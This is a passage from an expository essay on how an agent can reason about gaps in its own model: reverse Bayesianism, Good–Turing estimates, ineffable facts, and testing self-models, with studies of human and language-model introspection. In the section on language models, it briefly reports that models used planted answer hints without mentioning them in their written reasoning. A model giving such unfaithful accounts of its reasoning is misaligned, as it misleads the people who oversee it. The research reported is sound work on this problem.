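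Old evidence can also favour new hypotheses too easily. After any run of tosses, someone can propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that run and will land heads from now on. This hypothesis gives the past tosses a probability of 1, and when it fails, a new one of the same kind can replace it. An ordinary Bayesian agent's predictions eventually come to match the true hypothesis if it is among those she considers. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee because it allows hypotheses fitted to past data in this way. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. Under this rule, the five positive tests would not favour the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, so the inspector would need another test, such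 as dipping a strip in clean water.

### Old credences after a new possibility appears

An agent who becomes aware of something new also has to decide what to do with the credences she already has. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that their ratios should stay the same. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that she had already considered and not ruled out,

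P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B),

where P is her credence before the discovery and P⁺ her credence after it. They called this rule reverse Bayesianism. For example, someone might think that tonight's film is in German with credence 2/3 and in French with credence 1/3, and then remember that the cinema also shows Spanish films. If she gives Spanish 0.1, the others should become 0.6 and 0.3.

The rule does not determine how much credence Spanish should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice further.

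Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. For example, you might see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. If somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, you can rationally come to think an affair less likely relative to friendship.

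The rule can also fail when the new possibility only divides the old ones more finely. For example, a filmgoer thinks tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because the cinema's owner has simple tastes. Since she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

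A defender of the rule could say that such people first become aware of a possibility without changing any ratios, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this second step would be an odd, spontaneous kind of learning, since the filmgoer receives no further information. They conclude that ratios should stay the same only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

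In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the agent first revise her list of possibilities and then extend her credences to the new list. He argues from Anna Mahtani's counterexamples that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. The cellar shows why the order matters, because the surveyor can list it in two ways that lead to different credences, both of which obey reverse Bayesianism. Suppose she gives 1/8 to each of the eight rooms and then learns of the cellar. If she lists it as a ninth place and gives it 0.1, her credence in each room drops to 0.1125. If she lists it as the lower part of room four, that room keeps its 0.125, which she divides between its two floors.

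Schipper (2025) also considers an agent who does not fully trust her old credences. She has several candidate sets of credences, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the set in which she is most confident. When she becomes aware of something new, she adjusts every set by reverse Bayesianism and also adjusts her confidence in the sets. If she is then most confident in a different set, she switches to it, and to an observer she seems to have violated reverse Bayesianism. This can happen even if she had only a very small doubt about the original set.

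A further complication is that the person who raises a new possibility may have an interest in the matter. A contractor who mentions that the building may have a cellar may be hoping to sell a survey of it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that using reverse Bayesianism to spread credence over the new possibilities could conflict with what we know of such a person's incentives. It therefore applies the rule only to possibilities still open after the agent has considered why she was told.

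### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Because infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probability distributions, a hypothesis can also leave some questions open. One hypothesis about the alternating coin might be that every even-numbered toss lands tails. It makes no claim about the other tosses, so its set contains every distribution, however complicated, on which the even-numbered tosses are certain to be tails. The coin's true behaviour belongs to this set, although the hypothesis describes only half of it. Realizability then requires only that one of the agent's partial descriptions be true.

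The agent chooses by the worst case, so a partial hypothesis makes it cautious about bets. Suppose someone offers tickets for 45p that pay £1 if the next toss is heads.

- An agent certain that the coin is fair expects to gain 5p on every ticket. If the seller offers tickets only before even-numbered tosses, the agent loses 45p each time and never learns why.
- An agent with the partial hypothesis declines those tickets. It would gladly pay 45p for a ticket on tails.
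- Before odd-numbered tosses, the second agent declines tickets on heads and on tails, because on some distribution in its set either would certainly lose.

The odd-numbered tosses always land heads, so the agent's caution in the last line makes it turn down a certain profit. An agent whose hypothesis left everything open would decline every bet that could lose. The agent can reduce the lost profit by considering many partial hypotheses and discarding those its observations refute, but if all of them are false, its model is misspecified in the same way as before. A catch-all without numbers is an extreme partial hypothesis, because its set contains every distribution that the explicit hypotheses leave out.

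### The chance of seeing something new

An agent can sometimes estimate from its own record how often it will meet something unfamiliar. Suppose the surveyor has noted 100 objects in the building, and 8 kinds of object appear exactly once in her notes. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

probability that the next object is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) ÷ (observations) = 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08.

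To see why, we can remove each of the 100 entries in turn and check whether the other 99 include an object of the same kind. They do for all but the 8 objects that are the only ones of their kind. So an object drawn from her record would be new, compared with the rest, 8% of the time. Using the observed frequencies alone would give new kinds a probability of zero.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, and that the surveyor can tell whether two objects are of the same kind. It fails if she works room by room and the objects come in sets. If every new kind of chair turns up six at a time, she will see hardly any kind only once, and so will expect too few new kinds. The estimate is also rough when it rests on so few kinds. Another 100 objects from the same source could easily have included five kinds seen once, or eleven.

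She can check the figure on data that she held back when she made it:

1. She divides 200 observations in half by date and makes a list of the kinds in the earlier half.
2. She calculates the estimate from the earlier half, which gives 0.08.
3. She counts the observations in the later half whose kind is not on the list. She does not add new kinds to the list as she goes, since that would lower the count.
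4. She compares the count with the expected 8.

A count of 5 or 12 would be unremarkable, but a count of 25 would suggest that one of the assumptions is false. She should divide the data by date, because a random division would mix early and late observations and hide any change in the source.

An agent could also use the estimate to decide how much credence to reserve for a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base that amount on how often the agent's awareness has proved incomplete before. But the estimate measures the chance of a new kind of observation, not the chance that the agent needs a new explanation. After 100 tosses of the alternating coin, the agent has seen 50 heads and 50 tails. No outcome has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is correct, since the next toss will be heads or tails,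 but the agent's hypotheses are all still false.

### Signs that a model has no room left

The inspector could have suspected a problem with her model before she thought of the test strips. Even under her best hypothesis, the probability of five positives was only 0.00032, and she would have expected about one. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically look for a new hypothesis when all the current ones make the evidence very improbable and other results would have been less surprising. Their theory does not cover the decision to look for one.

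Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 2^−100, so a low probability alone is no reason to doubt the model. An agent should ask whether its observations are less probable than its model led it to expect. Over a longer period, it can do this by counting surprises. If events to which it gave a probability of 5% or less should have happened about 10 times this year, but happened 40 times, the model is probably missing something.

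This test would not help with the alternating coin. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each toss a probability of 1/2 whichever way it lands, so the agent is never more surprised than the hypothesis predicts. The fault appears only in the pattern of the agent's errors. If the coin were fair and the tosses independent, about half of the 99 neighbouring pairs in 100 tosses would differ, but all of them do. To notice this, the agent has to calculate something that none of its hypotheses is about, such as how often a toss matches the one before. It could also check whether its errors depend on the time of day, the room it is in or what it did last.

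Other signs appear in the credences. They may keep swinging between the same hypotheses long after there is enough evidence to decide between them, as they did with the 0.3 and 0.7 coins. Or the agent may have to add a special exception to its best hypothesis after every few observations. The clearest sign is an observation that every hypothesis ruled out, like the surveyor's green walls. A model that gives a little probability to every possible observation will never produce that sign, so its users have to look for the others.

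## Saying that something is missing without making untestable claims

An agent that suspects a gap in its model has to describe the gap without knowing what is missing. "The house plan may leave out a cellar" is easy enough to check. "There are things that no one can refer to" may not make sense, though it looks like a much larger admission.

### A claim that seems to defeat itself

The phrase "things that no one can refer to" seems to refer to those things. If it does, anyone who uses it to assert that such things exist is referring to things they say no one can refer to. One argument concludes that no such things exist, because assuming they do leads to a contradiction.

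People who argue this way can accept that we have not thought of everything. A medieval scholar had no concept of caesium, or of massive objects bending light, but he could have spoken of "whatever people will discover in the next 500 years". The phrase is vague, and he could not have known what it covered, but it implies a way to find out, which is to live long enough and look. More generally, if an agent's circumstances keep it from knowing about something, it can refer to the thing as what it would know about in other circumstances. The argument applies only to things that nobody could pick out in any circumstances.

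The Irish philosopher George Berkeley used similar reasoning in 1710 to argue that nothing can exist outside all minds. If you try to conceive of a tree that nobody is conceiving of, he argued, you fail because you are conceiving of it yourself.

The usual reply is that "I am thinking that there is a tree nobody thinks of" does not imply "There is a tree I am thinking of." The surveyor can believe that some pebble in the yard will never cross anyone's mind, and she is very probably right. She can't give an example, because any pebble she chose would have crossed her mind. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, makes a related point about a particular object. If nobody ever represents any fact about the object, we could still represent the fact that it is unrepresented, but that would stop being true as soon as we did so.

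Immanuel Kant distinguished things as they appear to us from things in themselves, which he also called noumena. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he worried that even science may not show us the world as it really is. Friedrich Nietzsche objected that nothing is left of a thing once we take away all its relations, properties and activities. One defence of Kant is that he used the word "noumenon" mainly to mark a limit to our knowledge, not to describe what lies beyond it. Someone who also ascribes properties to noumena has a harder time explaining how she knows what she is talking about.

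There are at least three replies to the argument about reference. The simplest is that we can refer to a class without referring to any of its members, as the surveyor does with the pebbles. A defender of the argument may answer that even a class needs some connection to the speaker, such as the yard in front of her. But the speaker understands the words "thing", "connected" and "not", so it is not obvious why she can't combine them.

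Another reply is that what people can refer to depends on who they are. If two sealed boxes each have people inside, those in one box cannot refer to any particular object in the other, but an observer who sees both boxes can state this limit without contradiction. A man in a simulated world is similarly limited in referring to its programmer. He could still build a model of a world like his with a programmer outside it, and an onlooker would recognise whom the modelled programmer stands for. If there were two programmers, his model would not determine which of them he meant.

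A more cautious reply is that "everything" may have no sharp boundary. If so, a speaker could deny that any definite thing lies outside what she is talking about without asserting that nothing does.

The argument therefore works against someone who describes a particular thing and then says that no one can refer to it, but not against the general claim that such things exist. That claim could still be untestable, even if it is consistent.

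### Facts beyond our concepts

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that parts of reality might be permanently beyond our understanding. His argument, which Edward (2009) examines in *Nagel on Conceivability*, starts from people who have a mental age of nine all their lives and cannot grasp some truths that other adults can. There might be beings whose minds are above ours to the same degree, and they could say that we cannot grasp some truths that they can.

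Nagel's opponent holds that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. To talk about what we could never conceive of, we have to use general ideas such as "exists" and "is true". The opponent claims that these ideas cover no more than our more specific ideas of what might exist or be true. Edward complains that Nagel shows only why it is natural to reject this claim, and does not consider philosophers' reasons for accepting it.

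Donald Davidson, whom Nagel counts among his opponents, argued that no other language can express truths that ours cannot. For other people to have a conceptual scheme different from ours, he said, their beliefs would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He replied that we do not understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translating them. He relied on Tarski's account of truth, on which a theory of truth for German should tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence.

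Edward argues that Davidson could still accept Nagel's superior beings. Suppose a child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned. The adults explain how the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. They use only words the child knows, but the child cannot follow however often they explain it. Similarly, our language might be able to express every truth even if some truths are too complicated for us to understand. An agent can therefore have a gap in its understanding that no new vocabulary would fill.

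Hofweber asks instead whether there are facts we could not state. He sets practical limits aside. Nobody will ever state the distance between every pair of the roughly 10^24 grains of sand on Earth, but we could state any one of those distances. He also grants us a name for any object, however far away. He counts a fact as beyond us only if a being that could state it, and had mastered our language, still could not communicate it to us.

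He gives several arguments that such facts exist:

- Our minds evolved to deal with stable objects of medium size, so we have no reason to expect them to suit all of reality.
- A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Other creatures could be to us as we are to the bee.
- If the facts and what we can state matched exactly, there should be an explanation, and none is apparent.

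Hofweber explains why we never run into such facts by comparing us to someone who knows only the integers and can only add, subtract and multiply. She only ever gets more integers, so she never finds out about ½, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two of her numbers. Similarly, when we can state a fact, we can usually also state its causes, so looking for causes leads us only to more facts we can state. Hofweber calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), he argues that it supports humility in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry. We can expect to be able to state who ate the apple, but we should be less sure of our answer to "Is everything material?"

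Hofweber then questions an assumption behind all these arguments, that facts are things that exist independently of our descriptions. On the view he prefers, "that snow is white" does not name anything, and "every fact" generalises over the sentences of our own language. He also allows for sentences about objects we have no name for. We can state each of these, so it is true that we can state every fact, and more advanced aliens could not represent more facts than we can. He denies that this is like a man claiming to own everything when he means only everything that is his. Talk of facts never had a wider range, he argues, so we are not leaving any out. He accepts that whether we use the words this way is largely an empirical question about language.

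A robot with a poorer language could reason the same way. Suppose it has no words for money or debt. If its phrase "every fact" generalises over its own sentences, it will conclude that it can state every fact, although it would not understand its builder's account of the economic crisis in Greece. Even if Hofweber is right about our language, the robot's conclusion should not reassure its builder. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also argues that if parts of reality are beyond us, we should not describe them as facts or truths that we cannot represent.

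### Numbers without a definition

Hofweber considers another argument that there are facts we cannot state. We could put all the sentences of a language in an endless numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every real number, meaning every point on an unbroken line. There are therefore more facts about real numbers than there are sentences. Hofweber answers that this is only a shortage of names, which disappears once we allow a name for any object.

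A simpler version, popular among mathematicians, concludes that some real numbers have no definition, because there are fewer definitions than real numbers. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the "math-tea argument". It seems to be an admission of ignorance that anyone could prove.

A formula defines a number if it is true of that number and of nothing else. For example, "*x* × *x* = 2 and *x* > 0" defines √2. What we can define depends on our vocabulary:

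- With only "less than", we cannot define any number, because sliding the whole line to the left or right leaves the order unchanged.
- With addition and multiplication as well, we can define exactly the algebraic numbers. These are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, and they include √2 but not π.

The counting argument works for any fixed structure and vocabulary of this kind. It fails when the structure is the entire universe of sets and the vocabulary is that of set theory. To count the definable numbers, we would have to match each one with its definition, and set theory has no way to express this match:

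1. Suppose there were a formula meaning "definition D picks out *x*".
2. For any sentence S, consider the definition "S, and *x* has no members". It picks out the empty set if S is true, and nothing if S is false.
3. We could therefore use the formula to express "S is true" for every sentence S. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

Every real number might have a definition. A model of set theory is any collection of objects that satisfies the axioms, and Hamkins and colleagues show that if the standard axioms are consistent, some models contain only definable objects. The basic construction starts from a model with a definable ordering of all its objects, in which any property that some object has is had by a first object. We then discard every object that has no definition. If an axiom requires an object with some definable property, the first such object has a definition, so it remains. The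 remaining objects form a model of the axioms in which everything is definable.

This is consistent with Cantor's theorem. From outside the model, we can list its objects by listing their definitions, but that list is not itself an object in the model, so it is still true inside the model that no list contains every real number. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, proves that we can enlarge any countable model of set theory to one in which every object is definable. We can also enlarge it to one in which some objects are not definable.

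These results show that counting alone cannot prove that some real numbers lack definitions, though they do not show that every real number has one. The argument still establishes that if a model contains a table matching its definable numbers with their definitions, then it also contains real numbers missing from that table.

The case resembles the two sealed boxes. Someone who studies a fixed language from outside it can prove that some numbers cannot be defined in it. She cannot apply the same proof to the whole of her own language, because she cannot express "definable in this language" in it.

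### Newman's objection

An agent might try to describe only the structure of what it cannot see. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell suggested that structure is most of what we know about the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that if we know only the structure of that world, we know little more than how many things are in it.

Suppose the surveyor says, "There are four objects behind the wall, and some relation links them in a ring, the first to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth and the fourth to the first." Behind the wall is a heap containing a boot, a candle, a key and a spoon. We can write down four pairs:

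(boot, candle), (candle, key), (key, spoon), (spoon, boot).

If any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, then this set does, and it links the objects in a ring. Four objects form 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, and a relation can include or omit each one, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 relations. Six of them form a ring of the kind she described. This is true of any four objects, so her claim can be false only if there are not four objects behind the wall.

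She can say more by specifying the relation. "Each object is tied to the next with string" is false of the heap, and she could discover that by opening the wall. But "tied" is not a purely structural word, and she learned it from string she has seen. Carnap's nameless railway map is informative for the same reason, because its lines stand for railway lines and not for arbitrary lists of pairs. To address this difficulty, Carnap tried to restrict his system to "founded" relations, which correspond to something we can experience. Others restrict the claim to natural relations without saying which ones. That restriction excludes most of the 65,536 relations, but explaining "natural" requires more than structure.

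An agent that says "What my model omits has some structure" has therefore added almost nothing to "My model omits something."

### Admissions of ignorance and their tests

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet her beliefs cannot all be true.

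Suppose the surveyor has 1,000 beliefs about the building, with a credence of 0.99 in each, and treats them as independent. The probability that they are all true is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

and she should expect about 10 of them to be false. There is no inconsistency in these credences. The paradox arises only if she turns each high credence into a plain belief and then expects all her beliefs to be true together.

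The figure depends heavily on the beliefs being independent. If all 1,000 came from a single plan and were true or false together, the probability that they are all true would be 0.99. She also has to make the admission about a fixed list. If "Some of my beliefs are false" were on the list and all the others were true, that belief would be true if and only if it was false.

She can test this admission by checking a random sample. If she checks 100 beliefs, she has about a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and finding one would prove her right. The sample also tests her credences. If they are accurate, she should expect about one mistake and has only about a 0.3% chance of finding five or more, so finding eight would be a good reason to think she is overconfident.

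Other admissions are harder to test. In this table they run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

| Admission | What would test it |
|---|---|
| "Some of my 1,000 beliefs are false." | Checking a sample |
| "About 8 of the next 100 objects will be of a new kind." | Counting them |
| "There is a hidden space behind the north wall." | Measuring the building inside and out |
| "The builder knows things about this place that I have no words for." | Asking the builder to explain them |
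| "None of my theories is true." | Refuting the theories one by one |
| "There are things that no one in my position could detect." | Observations by someone elsewhere, or a theory that implies such things |
| "There is something that no one could ever detect." | Nothing |

The second admission is a Good–Turing estimate. It is easy to test partly because it has a deadline. If the surveyor had said only "I will see something new one day", a single new object could prove her right, but nothing could prove her wrong, because she could always wait longer. The builder's explanation tests the fourth admission. The surveyor was right about what her language could express if she has to learn a new concept before she understands the explanation, and wrong if she understands all of it immediately.

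The surveyor can test the catch-all hypothesis, "None of my theories is true," only vaguely, because the surveyor has no definite figure for how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

The last admission has no effect on what she expects to see, even though it looks like the most humble one. Every observation is equally probable whether or not the undetectable thing exists, so her credence in it never changes. The admission also does not help her detect any mistake in her model, and an agent that made only this admission would act just as confidently as one that admitted nothing.

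### Places that no one here can observe

This ranking may seem too strict about distant things. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light sent today from some regions will never reach us, and no one on Earth will ever observe what is happening there now. Yet cosmologists are confident that these regions contain galaxies, and they seem to have good reasons. We still receive old light from some of those galaxies, and it would be strange if they vanished when they crossed the cosmological horizon.

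To see how evidence can support such a claim, suppose a cosmologist considers three theories:

- On theory A, matter is spread evenly through space, including beyond the horizon. She gives this a credence of 0.6.
- Theory B agrees with A up to the horizon, but there is nothing beyond it. She gives this 0.1.
- On theory C, all matter belongs to a single island that ends well inside the horizon. She gives this 0.3.

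She then observes galaxies far outside the supposed island, which rules out C. Her credence in A, and in galaxies beyond the horizon, rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. She can therefore test the claim that there are galaxies beyond the horizon, although she cannot falsify it.

The observation left A six times as probable as B, as it was before. She prefers A because B requires a special exception at a boundary that depends on where we happen to live. This is a judgement about plausibility that no telescope on Earth could confirm.

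A tested theory does not support every undetectable thing someone attaches to it. Suppose a friend proposes that every galaxy contains a spirit that affects nothing, and the cosmologist gives this a credence of 0.01 whichever theory of matter is true. When she rules out C, "A is true and there are spirits" becomes more probable, but so does "A is true and there are no spirits", and her credence in spirits remains 0.01. The observation supported distant galaxies because A implies them and C excludes them.

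Distant galaxies also belong higher in the table than the spirits, because someone living near one could see it. A builder can include such galaxies in a model as long as the model records which theory the belief in them depends on. If a later observation counts against that theory, the agent should also become less confident that the galaxies exist.

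## Checking a self-model against behaviour

Because someone can watch what an agent does, its claims about itself are often easier to check than claims about galaxies beyond the horizon, which we can test only through theories that imply them.

Suppose the surveyor predicts which door she will take at each of 100 junctions and gets 80 right. Her self-model is fairly accurate, but she may simply have noticed that she usually turns left. To find out whether she knows more than that, we can ask her colleague to make the same predictions using only what an onlooker could have observed, such as her past routes and the layout of each junction. If he also gets 80 right, her score is no evidence that she has information about herself that he lacks. If he gets only 65, she seems to have some.

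A tie does not prove that she has no inside knowledge. If her habits are so regular that her colleague is always right, she cannot do better.

### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

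Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied that the stockings' position influenced their choice to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual sceptical readings of the case are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. For example, a shopper might be right that the last pair seemed sheerer to her and wrong only about why it seemed so.

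The stocking study had no outside observers, but Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran another that did. Women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers made four judgments about the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who never saw the application said how such details would influence their own judgments. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

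| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers did just as well on that judgment, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common-sense theories about what influences people. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers with a general description of the case.

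Critics who reanalysed the study objected to its statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own reasoning. Each correlation also compares group averages for only five details, so it cannot show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those reported afterwards, they noticed at most 26%.

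In the other cases, people defended a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph. Some memory of the real choice had therefore survived.

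Researchers have found the same effect, called choice blindness, with tastes and smells. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants miss the swap even after accounting for their attention and engagement. These experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence of self-knowledge. They do not measure how well people understand their ordinary choices, because no outsider made any predictions.

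### Predictions about generosity and deadlines

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people to predict their own good behaviour and that of their peers. In one study, students said whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for this study and two others:

| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual rate |
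|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People were too optimistic about their own behaviour and predicted other people's more accurately. They also expected circumstances to affect other people more than themselves. In a later study, students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected being in a group to reduce other people's helping by 22 percentage points, and the actual reduction was 27.

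*Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three further studies in which people from individualist cultures made the same overestimate, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. People can also underestimate how well they will behave. *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) describes a study in which people behaved more honestly than they had predicted, which two researchers have since tried to replicate.

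Predictions can be wrong about the overall rate of a behaviour, or they can fail to distinguish the people who will act from those who won't. People's predictions about themselves can be too optimistic on average and still make this distinction better than an outsider's predictions. In one voting study, people's predictions about themselves had a correlation of .51 with what they did. Strangers who knew five facts about a person did almost as well, at .48, but those facts concerned the person's own view of the election, so the strangers had some of that person's inside knowledge.

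Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. That average leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so it understates the delay. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 48.6 days. Their best estimates still correlated at .77 with the actual times. Adding about three weeks to every estimate would have removed the average error and kept the information about who would finish first.

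Buehler and colleagues also compared students' predictions about a computer assignment with observers' predictions. The students expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers expected them to take 8.5. The students' predictions were off by an average of 1.8 days and the observers' by 2.7, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the voting study, the observers had read the students' own predictions, so they were not true outsiders.

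*Backward planning* reports that people underestimate completion times for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Correcting this bias does not necessarily make individual predictions more accurate. When Buehler and colleagues had students relate their past experience to the current assignment, the students were no longer too optimistic on average, but their predictions were no closer to the actual times.

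People may judge themselves more accurately on traits that others cannot see. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that we are better than others at judging our own anxiety or self-esteem, while people who know us well are better at judging how funny or assertive we are.

### The same test on language models

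A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its explanations can be as unreliable as the shoppers'. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints about the answer in a question, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Researchers can compare a model's account of itself with an outsider's more easily than they can a person's, because they can train a second model on exactly the same record of the first one's behaviour.

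Binder and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on selected examples) to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions. One such property might be whether the answer contains an even number. They also fine-tuned another model to predict the first one's answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model's own states that an outsider lacks.

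In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues objected that the second model might do worse simply because it is a different model. Someone who shares your tastes can predict what you will order for dinner by asking what she would order, without any access to your thoughts. Song and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences with the models' stated judgements about those sentences, such as whether they were grammatical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the number of models at 21. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict, given that a model is always most similar to itself.

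A different experiment from 2025 gave more support to privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain that researchers fine-tuned two models to make choices using random weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might give ceiling height a lot of weight and rent hardly any. The models then reported their weights in a separate conversation, so they could not work them out from their own answers. The reports correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights that drove the choices. Guesses by models without this training correlated at only .10 and −.01. Those models had not seen the choices either, so the comparison rules out guessing from common sense but does not test an outsider with the same evidence.

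Some correct self-reports can be explained by the text the model has just written, from which any reader could make the same guess. One study found that a model could correctly report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the model's report depended on the style of the sentence. After writing a "crazy" sentence on request, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

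The results from 2026 remain divided:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helped other models predict its behaviour. Its own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This was true of every family tested, including Gemma 3, the only one whose models did not write out their reasoning first.
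- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how they would behave if the question changed, and trained each to predict the other as well. In both cases the outsider did as well as the model predicting itself.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concluded that what models say about themselves is mostly generic. It asked whether their self-descriptions predicted their behaviour across different contexts, and compared them with a baseline drawn from other models' behaviour. More capable models did not describe themselves better.

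The three studies tested different abilities, so they do not contradict one another. A model might predict its answer to one question and still describe its general habits poorly. The first study used no explanations from closely related models, so Song and colleagues could reply that such a model might have explained the answers equally well. Its result is good evidence that these explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that it comes from introspection. The second study tested only two fairly small models, so its result may not apply to larger ones.

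### What a good score leaves open

Even if an agent predicted its own behaviour better than any outsider could, we would not know how it did so. In the experiment with random weights, training may have stored a fact such as "I care about ceiling height" alongside the habit. The model could then report its weights by recalling that fact, without observing its own decisions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. He denies that it shows explicit awareness of their own processing.

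A score also covers only the behaviour someone sampled. The small robot whose self-model left out its motor temperature might predict its own behaviour perfectly throughout a cool week, then get it wrong on the first hot afternoon. A test on 1,000 cool days would not reveal the omission.

### Testing a self-model

An agent should state a credence with each prediction, because "I will probably turn left" should receive a smaller penalty than "I will certainly turn left" when the agent turns right. The penalty can be the squared difference used earlier to measure the inaccuracy of Alice's credence in her promotion. The penalty for a credence of 0.9 is then 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. An agent that expects to be right 70% of the time gets the lowest average penalty by stating 0.7, so it has no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

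Suppose the surveyor makes 100 predictions about her own choices, and 70 come true.

- If she gives each prediction 0.9, her average penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. She would have done just as well by saying 0.5 every time.
- If her colleague knows only her past success rate and gives each prediction 0.7, his average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- If she gives 0.9 to 50 predictions and gets 45 of them right, and gives 0.5 to the other 50 and gets 25 right, her average penalty is (0.09 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.17.

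In the first case, she is surer than her record justifies, which Moore and Healy (2008) call overprecision. In the last case, she beats her colleague although the same number of predictions come true, because she can tell which ones are doubtful. If the choices are independent, a gap of 0.04 over 100 predictions is unlikely to be due to luck, but over 25 predictions it easily could be.

The whole test takes six steps:

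1. Choose the situations before seeing any results, and include unfamiliar ones. Vary some details at random, such as which door is on the right, to reveal causes the agent would not think of.
2. Record the agent's predictions and credences before it acts. If possible, keep them from whatever part of the agent makes the choice, since an agent can fulfil or defy a forecast it knows about.
3. Give several outsiders the same public evidence but not the agent's own predictions. At least one of them should be as similar to the agent as possible.
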